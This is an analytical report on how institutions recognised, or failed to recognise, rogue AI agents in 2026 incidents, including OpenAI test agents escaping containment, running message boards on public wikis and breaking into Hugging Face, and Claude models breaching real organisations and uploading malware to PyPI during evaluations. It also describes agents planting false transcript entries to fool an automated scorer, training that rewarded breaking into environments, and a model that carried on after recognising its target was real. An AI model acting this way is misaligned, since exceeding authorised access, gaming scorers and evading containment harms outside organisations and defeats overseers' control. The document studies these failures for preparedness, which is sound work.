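Even officials who believe a warning may not know whose job it is to act. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Without one, each office can reasonably wait for another to move first. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes a scale of warning levels to help with this. At level 1, warning signs appear only in research or controlled tests, while level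 2 includes isolated incidents in real use. Such a scale is useful only if each level obliges a particular person to act.

Defences are hard to fund because they cost money now and bring benefits later, if at all. MDWiki's *Predictable surprise* lists this mismatch among the typical features of the problems that Bazerman and Watkins study, along with competing interests that would lose from a change. The mismatch may also explain why, according to Gruetzemacher (2026), researchers have done extensive work on preventing a loss of control but very little on what to do once an AI system is already operating outside human control.

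RAND, an American research organisation, tested the last link in four exercises in 2025. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how 50 people, in groups of 11 to 14, played the US president's senior national security advisers. About a third were current or former officials and the rest were analysts. In the first half of each exercise, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack and were spreading around the world.

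If the players blamed China, they wanted to move forcefully to prevent further Chinese action, for example around Taiwan, but if they blamed a rogue agent, they wanted China's immediate help in locking down networks. They could hardly do both, so misidentifying the attacker would have led them into level 2 naivety. They found some measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. But they said that the United States had neither a plan for finding and shutting down infected systems nor the means to carry one out.

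The exercise made the threat easier to recognise than it would be in a real crisis, because after a week a briefing identified the attackers as AI agents. It is therefore better evidence of how officials would respond than of how long they would take to recognise it.

Bazerman and Watkins's evidence is fairly thin. *Predictable Surprises, by Bazerman and Watkins* (2005), a review of their book, criticizes them for relying mainly on two cases, the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the collapse of the energy company Enron. Both are disasters, so the selection problem in the studies of Pearl Harbor and NASA applies here too. The Enron case also suggests that a broken chain is not always a sign of naivety, because auditors had plenty of experience with dishonest accounts and still failed to act.

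The chain can also work faster than experts expect. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2028, and a 50% chance by 2030. In June 2026, shortly after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. This may not count as restricting a first release, but it came much earlier than one would expect from those odds.

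### Builders with reasons to hurry

One objection is that the people best placed to test and restrain AI agents also profit from releasing them. Similarly, settlers who wanted to hunt foxes released them in Australia, where the foxes harmed other species.

Stix and colleagues expect growing economic and strategic pressure to use AI systems in more important settings and to give them more permissions. They think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems have enough access and ability that a fault could cause a loss of control. Commercial pressure can also affect testers. METR let companies leave its assessment silently at any point and remove private information from the public report. It admits that the need for good relations with the companies influenced some of its decisions, and that it left out some unflattering claims that were neither firmly supported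 nor central to its conclusions.

Testing before release can itself be dangerous. The July agents escaped containment during a test, after OpenAI had deliberately weakened their tendency to refuse hacking tasks. Voss points out that the company already knew its filters could block such attacks, but he also gives the best defence of its decision, comparing it to crash tests that engineers can only run with the brakes removed. Testers can't measure the full extent of a model's abilities while a filter stops it from trying. Containment matters more when those filters are off.

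Companies also prepare for the political problem as well as the technical one. In *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt*, Curi (2026) reported that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other firms were rehearsing for the political reaction to an AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack. The planning focused mainly on educating members of Congress. The executives saw no chance of passing regulation at the time but wanted to shape the laws that politicians would seek after a catastrophe. OpenAI said it runs preparedness exercises on a range of scenarios and does not treat any of them as inevitable.

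The objection doesn't refute the case for foresight, but it makes it less certain that builders will use their ability to test and alter agents, even though a company whose agents break into other firms has reasons to avoid doing it again. It also suggests that good intentions at AI companies would not be enough. The best forecasts come from those companies and the researchers who work with them, while the organisations that will have to recognise a rogue agent include hospitals, local banks and courts. The forecasts will protect these organisations only if somebody passes them on and the organisations can use them.

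### Whether public concern amounts to preparedness

The public is already wary of AI, according to Curi, who expects the first serious harm from an unsafe system to turn people further against the technology and the leaders of AI companies.

Many security professionals are worried too. The IST survey (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *AI and the Future of National Security*) had 111 respondents and ran from late April to mid-July 2026, so it had largely finished before the Hugging Face break-in became public. Most respondents put the risk of an AI catastrophe at or above the level they considered acceptable. Dozens of those with government experience put the odds of losing control of AI at one in ten or higher (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Dozens of current, former officials...*). The sample was small, and people who already worry about AI may have been more willing to answer.

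The survey suggests that the second link in the chain, belief, holds fairly well among security professionals, but it is not evidence that the later links hold. In their foreword to the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) survey, retired general Jack Shanahan and the institute's head, Philip Reiner, call the "gap between judgment and action" its most basic finding. Respondents named speed of response as the largest gap in defending against AI threats, and some complained in the institute's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* that senior officials lack technical expertise. In a separate Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 foreign policy experts, Brandt and Segal found that respondents disagreed on almost everything but agreed that no one is prepared to govern the AI capabilities that may be coming.

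Concern can still help, because governments can spend money on defences more easily when voters are worried about AI. But those voters may want slower development or a ban, and neither would help a bank recognise an agent already using one of its accounts. A more informative poll would ask banks, hospitals and courts whether they have ever rehearsed against an AI agent, and who would be in charge if one got into their systems.

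## The case that AI agents are not a new kind of threat

People who hold the deflationary view argue that AI agents are software, that companies sometimes run software carelessly and criminals use it to do harm deliberately, and that defences against both already exist. They reject the assumption, shared by people who expect institutions to be naive and people who trust in foresight, that institutions face a new kind of opponent.

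The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor hold a general form of this view, regarding AI as a "normal" technology like electricity. They complain that utopians and pessimists alike treat AI as "akin to a separate species", in a passage quoted by the Berkman Klein Center (2025). Dean Ball treats self-sovereign agents this way. Narayanan and Kapoor don't deny that AI will matter a great deal, as electricity did.

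Security practitioners make a narrower version of this argument about the Hugging Face break-in. The SANS Internet Storm Center wrote in a diary entry, *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, that "the techniques were mundane; the autonomy was not." The agents used exposed credentials and unknown software flaws, as skilled human intruders do. The new element was that they put the whole chain together without supervision. On this account, AI makes attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous without changing the techniques.

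One of the diary's supporting figures has not held up well. It cites tests such as ExploitGym, on which the strongest models solved roughly 10–20% of the tasks. But the models that OpenAI tried had solved 78% of ExploitGym's tasks between them. That measure is more generous, because it counts a task as solved if any one of many attempts succeeds, but an attacker can also make many attempts.

*The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau 2026), written by a security engineer, argues that most of what OpenAI presented as the capability of its models was "a joint property of the model" and its environment. OpenAI gave each test run its own container, but many runs logged in with the same credentials to the shared package server, which needed internet access to do its job. The agents therefore did not have to hack anything to create their message board. Makers of web browsers have long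 assumed that hostile code will eventually get out of a sandbox, the sealed environment meant to hold it, so they add further barriers and monitoring. Horatau criticizes OpenAI for not doing the same.

### "Rogue AI" or human error

Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reported that observers saw the events as the first real case of a scenario researchers had long feared. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called that the wrong story. In the AI Now Institute's *What really happened when OpenAI bots escaped a cybersecurity test*, she blames OpenAI for neglecting basic engineering and says that talk of autonomous models gives the company a convenient excuse. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, makes a similar complaint about words such as "thinking" and "wanting".

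In *The AI That Hacked Its Way Out and the Hype That Followed*, the legal scholar Kate Klonick (2026) warns that a misleading account of how OpenAI's models hacked a real company could lead to the wrong laws. She argues that OpenAI's apology doubled as an advertisement, since it described models so capable that they hacked the company by accident. She borrows the term "criti-hype" from the historian Lee Vinsel for criticism that accepts an industry's grandest claims about itself. Members of Congress proposed a mandatory kill switch the next day, which would address a machine that is too powerful, but Klonick sees a company that turned off its own safeguards and contained its tests badly, with no outside oversight and no clear liability. She would prefer compulsory incident reports, independent audits of containment, security standards for internal tests and liability for harm to outsiders.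 People can support those rules without believing that models are about to go rogue. She concedes that safety researchers can claim some vindication, because they had warned of this scenario for years.

Part of the disagreement is about the word "rogue". *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity professor, who says that the agent had "not gone rogue" because it did what it was asked, by cheating. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, calls it "definitely rogue" because hacking another company went far beyond what OpenAI intended. Woodward is denying that the agent rebelled, and Hobbhahn doesn't claim that it did. If "rogue" means only unauthorised, Hobbhahn is right, but that doesn't show that the agent was malicious.

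An incident can involve both human error and a rogue agent. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* points out that a company can be responsible for its models without fully controlling them. Similarly, an owner who leaves a gate open is at fault if their dog bites a neighbour, but someone still has to catch the dog.

The more useful disagreement is about what needs fixing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes cases in which its Claude models broke into the systems of real organisations during tests. The models were told in their prompt that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open. Anthropic considers this closer to a "harness and operational failure" (the harness is the software around the model) than to a failure of alignment, the effort to make a model act as its developers intend. It admits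 that the line between the two is not sharp. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI concluded that its own incident was as much a failure of alignment as of security.

Anthropic's evidence only partly fits its label. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that it had reached a real company, and carried on. Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong if the internet were real, then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the date on the systems was 2026. A newer test model stopped once it decided that its target was real. All three had the same unintended internet access, so that access cannot explain why only one stopped. The choice of model seems to have mattered, although the tasks also differed and Anthropic warns against drawing strong conclusions from three isolated incidents.

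OpenAI found that its training had sometimes rewarded agents that completed a task by breaking into parts of their environment, and that such probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the main model. A better firewall would not remove that habit. But OpenAI also found that a model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's normal instructions and harness, which is good evidence for Horatau's point that the environment matters as much as the model.

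### What follows if the view is right

If agents are not a new kind of threat, institutions have no new category to learn. In Carthey and Blumstein's terms, a strange-looking predator can still belong to a familiar archetype. A security team could then mistake an agent for a person without consequence, and even a long delay in recognizing it as an agent would do little harm, as long as the team had noticed an intruder of some kind.

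The right defenses would also be familiar. Under least privilege, each account gets only the access its work requires, so an agent that needs to download software packages cannot also leave messages where they are stored. Separated networks keep a test machine from reaching the internet through a shared server. Short-lived credentials expire within hours or days, so an agent that finds them in a public dataset months later cannot use them.

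Government agencies recommended this approach before the July break-in. The Australian Signals Directorate wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) with agencies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and New Zealand. It states that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems" and tells organisations to manage agents within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. It also advises them to use agents only for low-risk tasks.

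OpenAI agrees about the fundamentals. It also calls groups of attacking agents "a dramatic shift in offensive attacker capability", which is compatible with that view. It reasons that agents can search for every gap, so a company can no longer rely on any single control and needs several that work independently.

The agencies, too, concede that rules designed for people don't always work on agents. They describe a company that gives a purchasing agent broad access to its financial systems. An attacker hijacks a minor tool that the agent uses, then alters contracts and approves payments. Least privilege would limit the damage, but the audit log, an equally familiar defence, would delay its discovery by looking normal, because a trusted agent carried out every step.

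### Familiar moves at an unfamiliar pace

A familiar attack can still defeat a defence that relies on the attacker being slow. The security company Rapid7 argues that human intruders usually pause between scouting a network, breaking in and spreading through it, and that defenders use these pauses to intervene. Agents can run these stages together. Rapid7 sells security products, so it has an interest in this argument. But a commentator in eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Reveals How AI Agents Breached Hugging Face*, who considers the rogue AI narrative "definitely overblown", is also alarmed by the agents' speed. They went from one compromised part of the system to full control of several server clusters in under 13 hours.

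Accounts of the attack's speed differ widely. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites a claim by Bloomberg's sources that the models did in hours what would take a human hacker weeks. A commentator for WeLiveSecurity, a site run by the security company ESET, argues that the attack was far from lightning-fast, since OpenAI's agents had been testing their limits since May, and blames people for failing to control them. The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* reports 17,600 actions over four and a half days. That averages one action every 22 seconds. The agents' endurance was more unusual than their speed, because a person with a few scripts could match that rate for an hour but not for four nights without sleep.

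It is less clear that this endurance exposed any naivety. Hugging Face's tools pieced together the signs of an attack but failed to page a human in time. The late alert might have been early enough against a human intruder, who would have needed to sleep, but failing to page staff promptly weakens defences against people too. Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar told reporters that the agent was "insanely noisy" and that a quieter human would have been much harder to catch. On that evidence, Hugging Face was in one respect better defended against the agent than against a person. That advantage may not last, because a criminal can instruct an agent to be quieter.

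### When the diagnosis hides the intruder

People can also fail to recognise an agent by calling what it does a configuration error. In late June, OpenAI's staff traced suspicious scanning to one of the company's own tests and advised that the test could continue. In early July, they repaired the compromised package server and restarted the tests. The next day, the agents were exchanging messages again, using a new method. The repairs made sense for a faulty server, but a security team that finds a human intruder in its network tries to remove the intruder before reopening it. OpenAI's staff could have taken that familiar step but did not, apparently because they thought they were dealing with a fault rather than an opponent.

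A deflationist can blame the breach on poor incident response. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) has that diagnosis in its title. But almost any security failure can be described this way, because every successful break-in gets past some defence that somebody could have built or run better. One could similarly blame the kākāpō's decline on its choice of nest sites rather than on introduced predators. Jake Williams of IANS, whom Klonick quotes, observed that different people may describe the same event as an escaped model or a badly built sandbox. A company can also relabel in the other direction, by presenting any unsecured entry point its agent found as proof of the agent's brilliance.

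A fairer test is to compare how an agent, a conventional tool and a person would respond to the same mistake. If someone had accidentally left the internet connected while testing an ordinary vulnerability scanner, the scanner might have probed the wrong computer, but it would not have done what Claude Mythos 5 did. The model tried to get a phone number to open an email account, found an email provider that didn't require one, registered with a public software library and uploaded malware there. Anthropic says that a human in the same exercise would probably have realised by then that it was no longer just a test. The misconfiguration was therefore more dangerous with an agent than it would have been with a scanner or a person.

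Any competent human hacker could have used the weak passwords that Claude guessed or the credentials that Hugging Face's users had left in public. The view that AI agents are not a new kind of threat is therefore convincing about how the agents got into other companies, but much less convincing about why they ended up attacking those companies during tests.

### Where the three views part

The disagreement is about whether institutions recognise agents, whether defences built against humans also work against agents, and how fast institutions adapt. The evidence should look different depending on which view is right.

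| Question | Evidence that institutions are naive | Evidence that foresight protects them | Evidence that agents are not a new kind of threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do institutions recognise agents? | They take longer to recognise an agent than an equally skilled person. | Those that studied forecasts or rehearsed recognise agents sooner than those that did not. | Mistaking an agent for a person makes no difference to the damage. |
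| Do defences built for humans carry over? | Defences that stop skilled people fail against agents of similar skill. | Institutions find and replace the weak defences before an agent exploits them. | The same basic measures stop people and agents about equally well. |
| How fast do institutions adapt? | They change only after suffering harm, and new models soon defeat the changes. | They change in response to warnings or to another organisation's loss. | Those with sound basic security have little to change. |

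An agent that gets in through a weak password is consistent with all three views, which means that many break-ins won't show which view is right. The answer may also vary between institutions, since a security team's existing defences could work against agents while a court's do not.

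## Were AI agents recognised in the break-ins of 2026?

By 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff had traced some strange traffic on their network to one of the company's own tests, so they knew that AI agents were behind it. They did not begin shutting the test down until 19 July, after the agents had broken into Hugging Face. To recognise a rogue agent, an institution must judge both that the actor is an AI agent and that it is doing something nobody authorised. With a human intruder, the second judgement usually follows from the first, since a stranger with administrator rights has no innocent reason to be there, but an AI agent does have an innocent reason to be in its developer's test environment. The recognition lag therefore ends only when the institution has made both judgements.

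### What OpenAI's staff noticed and decided

OpenAI's technical report gives enough dates to reconstruct most of the sequence.

| Date | What staff noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An agent using an improvised message board, and agents on the internet without permission | The agents carried on |
| 27 June | Scanning inside the research network, which they traced to a test | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
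| 5 July | An unauthorised administrator on an internal server | They took the server offline and cancelled credentials, and tests resumed on 7 July |
| 17 July | Hugging Face's public account of a break-in | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19 July | Unusual activity by accounts linked to the same server | They began stopping the test |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | They contacted Hugging Face and made the link |

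Someone at OpenAI noticed the agents on 26 May, 55 days before 20 July, and again on 27 June, 23 days before. The first observable sign came earlier and was arguably the first message on the board on 12 May, which makes the recognition lag 69 days. An agent had also written a stray file to the server on 20 April, but one odd file is a weak sign. Ending the count on 19 July, when staff decided the agents had to be stopped, shortens the lag by only a day.

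The failures in May and June were at level 1. Staff saw the agents and knew what they were, but did not treat them as a threat. Part of the problem, as with American agencies before Pearl Harbor, was that information did not reach everyone who needed it. The responders on 27 June had worked out that agents were leaving each other messages, but OpenAI says that on 5 July the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board or see why it mattered.

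The response of 5 July is harder to score. Staff treated the matter as a security incident, cancelling credentials and blocking the routes the agents had used, which would have been reasonable against an outside intruder. But when the tests resumed, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of new agents on the same network, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Many of them ran on a research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use. This was level 2 naivety, because those measures cannot keep out agents that the company itself launches.

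Stopping the June test would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents that carried it out started on or after 7 July. To prevent it, staff would have had to conclude that the tests themselves were unsafe, not just that one run had gone wrong.

The inquiry of 17 July looks odd in hindsight because Hugging Face had just described an attack by a swarm of autonomous agents, and less than two weeks earlier OpenAI had found that agents had taken over one of its own servers. Still, many organisations run agents, and OpenAI's staff believed they had fixed the problem. The company accepts that it could have responded sooner to some early signals.

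The signs were easy to read for anyone who looked. Wijk and colleagues found that agents often spelled out their plans in their reasoning and knew the attack was outside their task. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. OpenAI tested the system on an attack it already knew about, so the result probably overstates how well the system works. But it suggests that recognition was technically possible in early July.

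### What outside investigators could check

Wijk and Cotra work at METR, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI let them into its offices to study the agents' behaviour. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of the agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. At its height, over 90% of the agents then active on the board were taking part.

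Their investigation reveals little about who at OpenAI noticed what. OpenAI limited it to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the sightings in May and the alert of 19 July. The company's own investigation was also out of scope. The dates in the table therefore depend on OpenAI's own account, and OpenAI has an interest in how they look.

The access had other limits. The investigators spent six days on site over three visits, although the initial plan was for two days. They could ask for data but not fetch it themselves, and they could not run the research model that had driven most of the attack. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report, but the investigators state that they disclosed any removal that was important to their conclusions. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models.

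*OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports two criticisms of this arrangement. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, said that OpenAI's terms made a truly independent investigation impossible. David Krueger of the University of Montreal pointed out that groups like METR depend on the goodwill of the companies they examine. The investigators, Wijk and colleagues, partly concede this. They write that they knew their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some judgement calls, but they stand by their conclusions.

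The investigators could not read the evidence unaided. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), and gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model also behind about 5% of the attackers. These assistants made mistakes that went uncaught for some time, and the investigators could not rule out that the assistants had lied to them. At least 96 transcripts also contained false entries that the attacking agents had planted. Those that the investigators found were small experiments, apparently meant to fool an automated scorer rather than people. The engineer on call on 27 June had much less to go on than the three experts, who knew what they were looking for and still needed AI to find it.

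### What Hugging Face got right

The intrusion at Hugging Face ran from 11 to 13 July, mostly over a weekend. Staff detected it early the next week, and on 16 July Hugging Face announced that an autonomous AI agent system had carried it out from start to finish. Hugging Face therefore recognised that the intruder was an AI agent at most five days after the intrusion began.

Hugging Face could classify the intruder correctly because its records showed how the intruder behaved. The records contained more than 17,000 events, spread across many short-lived computing environments. The software behind this activity looked like a framework for security research by AI agents. Hugging Face was also already using language models to sort its security alerts, and its staff knew that such attacks had been forecast.

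None of this showed whose agents they were. The agents had logged in with other people's credentials and moved data through public services, so many of the traces led to bystanders. A developer had lost control of its own test, but Hugging Face considered only two explanations, both of which assumed a deliberate attack. Either someone had tricked a commercial model into ignoring its rules, or someone was using an open-weight model that had none. Hugging Face reported the matter to the police, which would make sense if a criminal were responsible.

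Attribution means establishing who or what carried out an act and who answers for it. Hugging Face had only partly established who or what was behind the break-in, and the two companies had to compare notes to complete the attribution. On 20 July, nine days after the intrusion began, OpenAI's staff contacted Hugging Face about the credentials they had found and learned that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server and an outside storage account that OpenAI had just linked to its agents.

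Hugging Face hardly needed to know the source of the attack to clean up its own systems. It closed the hole, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials, as it should after any intrusion. But without knowing the source, it could not ask the owner to switch the agents off. This mattered less than it might have, because a large share of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators never established, and the attack faded. Hugging Face passed levels 1 and 2. It is unclear whether it would have passed level 3 if the agents had kept going, since they had gained control of several server clusters before its staff responded.

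Commercial AI models refused to help Hugging Face's investigators analyse the attack, so the investigators turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, and did in hours what they say would usually take days. OpenAI had switched off its own safety filters for the agents in the test, so such filters constrained the investigators but not the agents that had broken in.

### What Anthropic found when it looked

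OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. Two days later Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests and began searching their records. By 24 July it had found three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations, and it notified those organisations on 27 July. This is a good example of one institution learning from another's loss, as people who trust in foresight would expect.

But the earliest of those incidents dated from April, so Anthropic's longest recognition lag was between 85 and 114 days. The signs had been in its records all along, and in some runs Claude had written that its target was real. This was the simplest kind of level 1 failure, in which an agent leaves traces in a log that nobody reads. Anthropic accepts that live monitoring, or a more thorough reading of the transcripts, could have revealed the problem sooner.

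Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which Claude had gained unauthorised access, or about one in 23,500. Someone reading a hundred transcripts a day would have found one about every eight months on average. The review took about a day, presumably because software did most of the searching and Anthropic now knew what to search for.

The three organisations that Claude broke into did worse. Two noticed nothing until Anthropic told them, and Anthropic had not yet managed to reach the third when it published its account on 30 July. At one, Claude got into a database and saw several hundred rows of real data.

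That is also a level 1 failure, but it is weak evidence of naivety. A company whose weak password lets Claude in may well miss a human intruder too. There are only two such organisations, and nobody has tested how they would have fared against a person.

The Python Package Index (PyPI), the public software library to which Claude uploaded malware, did much better. Its automated security systems removed the package after about an hour. The removal did not depend on knowing that an AI agent had uploaded the package. People who think agents are no new kind of threat would predict this. By then 15 computers had installed the package, but a human's malware could have done the same damage in that hour.

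### The wiki moderator who saw spam

DseWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers that anyone could edit, was founded in 2001 and nearly dormant by 2026. *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026) summarises a reconstruction of what happened there by the Nightingale Collective, a group of independent researchers. The agents were working on timed research questions and used the wiki to share answers with one another. On 11 May, they made test edits on a practice page for this type of wiki. On 24 May they began posting lists of links on DseWiki, and on 2 June a human moderator noticed and started cleaning up.

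Later accounts, including Business Today (2026), call what the moderator saw "spam". Spam was a reasonable guess, since bots have posted unwanted links on open wikis for decades. The moderator treated the pages as spam and deleted them by hand every evening for six weeks, which took tens of hours.

The moderator could not keep up with the agents, which made about 13,000 edits in a week after 16 June. *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that at the peak, the moderator deleted around 100 pages a day while the agents added about 400. In six weeks the agents created 4,584 pages, more than the 2,640 that people had written in 25 years. On 19 June the agents noticed that pages were disappearing in alphabetical order and made backup copies with names that began with "ZZZ".

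The moderator noticed the activity within nine days of the first posts on DseWiki, passing the first test of level 1, but misclassified it, failing the second. Deleting the pages was the right kind of response but too slow, which is level 3. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* reports that nobody noticed the wiki's use as a message board until late August. On 4 September, the day the story became public, Helmut Leitner, the wiki's operator in Graz, blamed AI agents in a notice on the front page and restricted editing to people with a password. That notice came 103 days after 24 May, though Leitner may have learned the truth somewhat earlier.

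Inexperience with AI agents probably did little of the harm. A password would have stopped ordinary spam of the same volume, and a volunteer looking after a quiet hobby site has little reason to expect either that much spam or AI agents. But a moderator who suspected real agents, instead of mistaking the posts for spam, might have written to OpenAI in June and given the company an outside warning before the attack on Hugging Face. About half of the accounts had names that referred to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher", according to Nolan. Anyone can pick such a name, though, and a moderator who thinks the posts are spam has no reason to take it seriously.

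OpenAI may have known about the agents without the warning. Activity on the wiki fell to zero on 22 June, and Nolan reports that it stopped abruptly after visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers infer that employees had discovered the agents and shut them down. If they are right, someone at OpenAI knew, five days before colleagues let the other test continue, that its agents were using a public website as a message board. The inference is plausible but uncertain, because the agents' training run could have ended for unrelated reasons, and more edits appeared on 1 and 2 July. Reuters reported only that by early September OpenAI officials had known for weeks, and OpenAI has not given a date.

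OpenAI acknowledged the incident publicly on 5 September. Two days later the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from the company, but Benton, in *Rogue OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki*, notes that the Commission would not say when. It is therefore unknown how long the regulator took to recognise the incident.

### More sites, once people knew what to look for

After the Hugging Face break-in, members of the Nightingale Collective asked an AI model what kinds of website agents might be able to write on. They found DseWiki by searching websites of those kinds.

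Others found more signs of agent activity within hours of the report. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, gave the published data to his own AI agent and had it search for the odd names and stock phrases that the agents used. By 10 September, volunteers claimed to have found probable agent activity on at least 14 websites, including a wiki for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of these finds consisted of a handful of posts, and many had not been independently confirmed. The original researchers added ten sites to their report. Cormac Slade Byrd, one of those researchers, told Fortune (2026) that the new finds pointed to activity before and after the period they had first studied.

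The speed of these discoveries supports the idea that recognition improves quickly with experience. Posts that had been public for months became easy to find once somebody had a description to match them against. Finding out who had sent the agents was harder, and the volunteers could not trace most of the new sites to any company.

In October the Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, reported that agents it attributed to OpenAI had edited its wikis, attacked a shared note-taking tool and burdened its servers with millions of requests. Januschewsky (2026), in *OpenAI-Agenten in Wikipedia*, stresses that the foundation discovered this itself and did not hear it from OpenAI. This time a website's operator identified both the agents and their probable source. The publicity in September may have helped, but Wikimedia also has professional staff and far better records than a hobby wiki.

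### How the lags compare with human intruders

These lags can count as evidence of naivety only when compared with those for human intruders. The best-known benchmark comes from Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, which publishes the median time that intruders spend in a network before anyone detects them. *M-Trends 2025* put the global median at 11 days for the intrusions Mandiant investigated in 2024. The median was 10 days when victims found the intruder themselves and 26 days when an outsider such as the police warned them.

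Mandiant measures the time until someone detects the intruder, so the fairest comparison is with the time it took to notice the agents at all, rather than the time it took to classify them correctly.

| Institution | Time to notice | Time to classify correctly | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, from 12 May | 14 days | 69 days | Level 1 in May and June, level 2 in July |
| Hugging Face, from 11 July | 2 to 5 days | At most 5 days | Passed levels 1 and 2 |
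| Anthropic, from April | 85 to 114 days | 85 to 114 days | Level 1 |
| Two organisations that Claude broke into | Not until Anthropic told them | Not until Anthropic told them | Level 1 |
| DseWiki, from 24 May | 9 days | Up to 103 days | Levels 1 and 3 |

Three of the five noticed the agents about as quickly as Mandiant's clients noticed people, or faster. OpenAI's later alerts were similarly quick. The 27 June alert came a day after agents took over the server, and the 19 July alert came 11 days after agents got back onto the internet. The organisations Claude broke into heard about it from an outsider, which is not unusual, since the same happened in 57% of Mandiant's cases.

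OpenAI and DseWiki were slow to decide what the activity was once people had seen it. No published figure shows how long companies take to make that decision about human intruders, and security staff do dismiss some alerts that turn out to be real. But the 5 July discovery at OpenAI allows a rough comparison. If the company had hired a human security tester and then found that the tester had created an unauthorised administrator account on a shared server, it would probably have suspended the tester and asked for an explanation before letting anyone repeat the exercise. The 27 June decision is weaker evidence, because human testers scan networks too, and staff who traced a scan to an authorised test might well let it continue.

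OpenAI's response on 19 July suggests that inexperience was part of the problem. Its staff began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the first alert, whereas three weeks earlier they had let a test continue after an alert. The later alert concerned more serious activity, so experience may not explain the whole change.

The comparison has weaknesses in both directions. Mandiant's figure is a median over many cases, from clients that had a serious intrusion and could pay for an investigation, while there are only a few agent cases. Human intruders usually try to stay hidden, whereas the agents at OpenAI wrote openly about what they were doing and their attack on Hugging Face was noisy. Institutions that need 11 days to find a careful human should find a noisy agent sooner, so they may be somewhat naive toward agents even if the detection times are equal.

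### The cases nobody knows about

The table includes only cases that somebody eventually recognised, so it probably understates the typical lag. In September, a few volunteers found new sites within hours using little more than a list of names and phrases, which suggests that many agents remain unrecognised.

The known cases are also the easier ones to find. Many of the agents on DseWiki had OpenAI's name in their own names. OpenAI and Anthropic had records of everything their agents did and could search them afterwards. A criminal who runs an open-weight model on rented computers will not publish a review like the one that covered 141,006 runs. In May, agents from an unrelated OpenAI project had also used exposed credentials to create a repository and small programs on Hugging Face's site. OpenAI discovered this by searching its own records, and it might never have been discovered if the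 agents had belonged to someone else.

Publicity can also bias the sample the other way. A company that spots a rogue agent within minutes and cancels its access has little reason to announce it, and journalists are unlikely to write about it. Dozens of quick detections could be missing as well. To find out which gap is larger, someone would have to release harmless agents into the systems of consenting organisations, send human testers into similar ones, and record how many of each the staff catch.

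## Whether science fiction helps or hinders recognition

Most of the people who had to recognise rogue agents in 2026 had never encountered one, but they had probably seen several in films. Fiction gives people second-hand experience, which bandicoots don't have. That experience could prepare people for a new threat or lead them to look for the wrong one.

### The stock figures

Three figures recur in stories about AI. The first is the robot with a human body, such as the Terminator. The second is the single mind that becomes self-aware, such as Skynet, the military computer in the *Terminator* films. The third is the machine that hates people and says so. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", the robots issue a leaflet declaring humanity their enemy.

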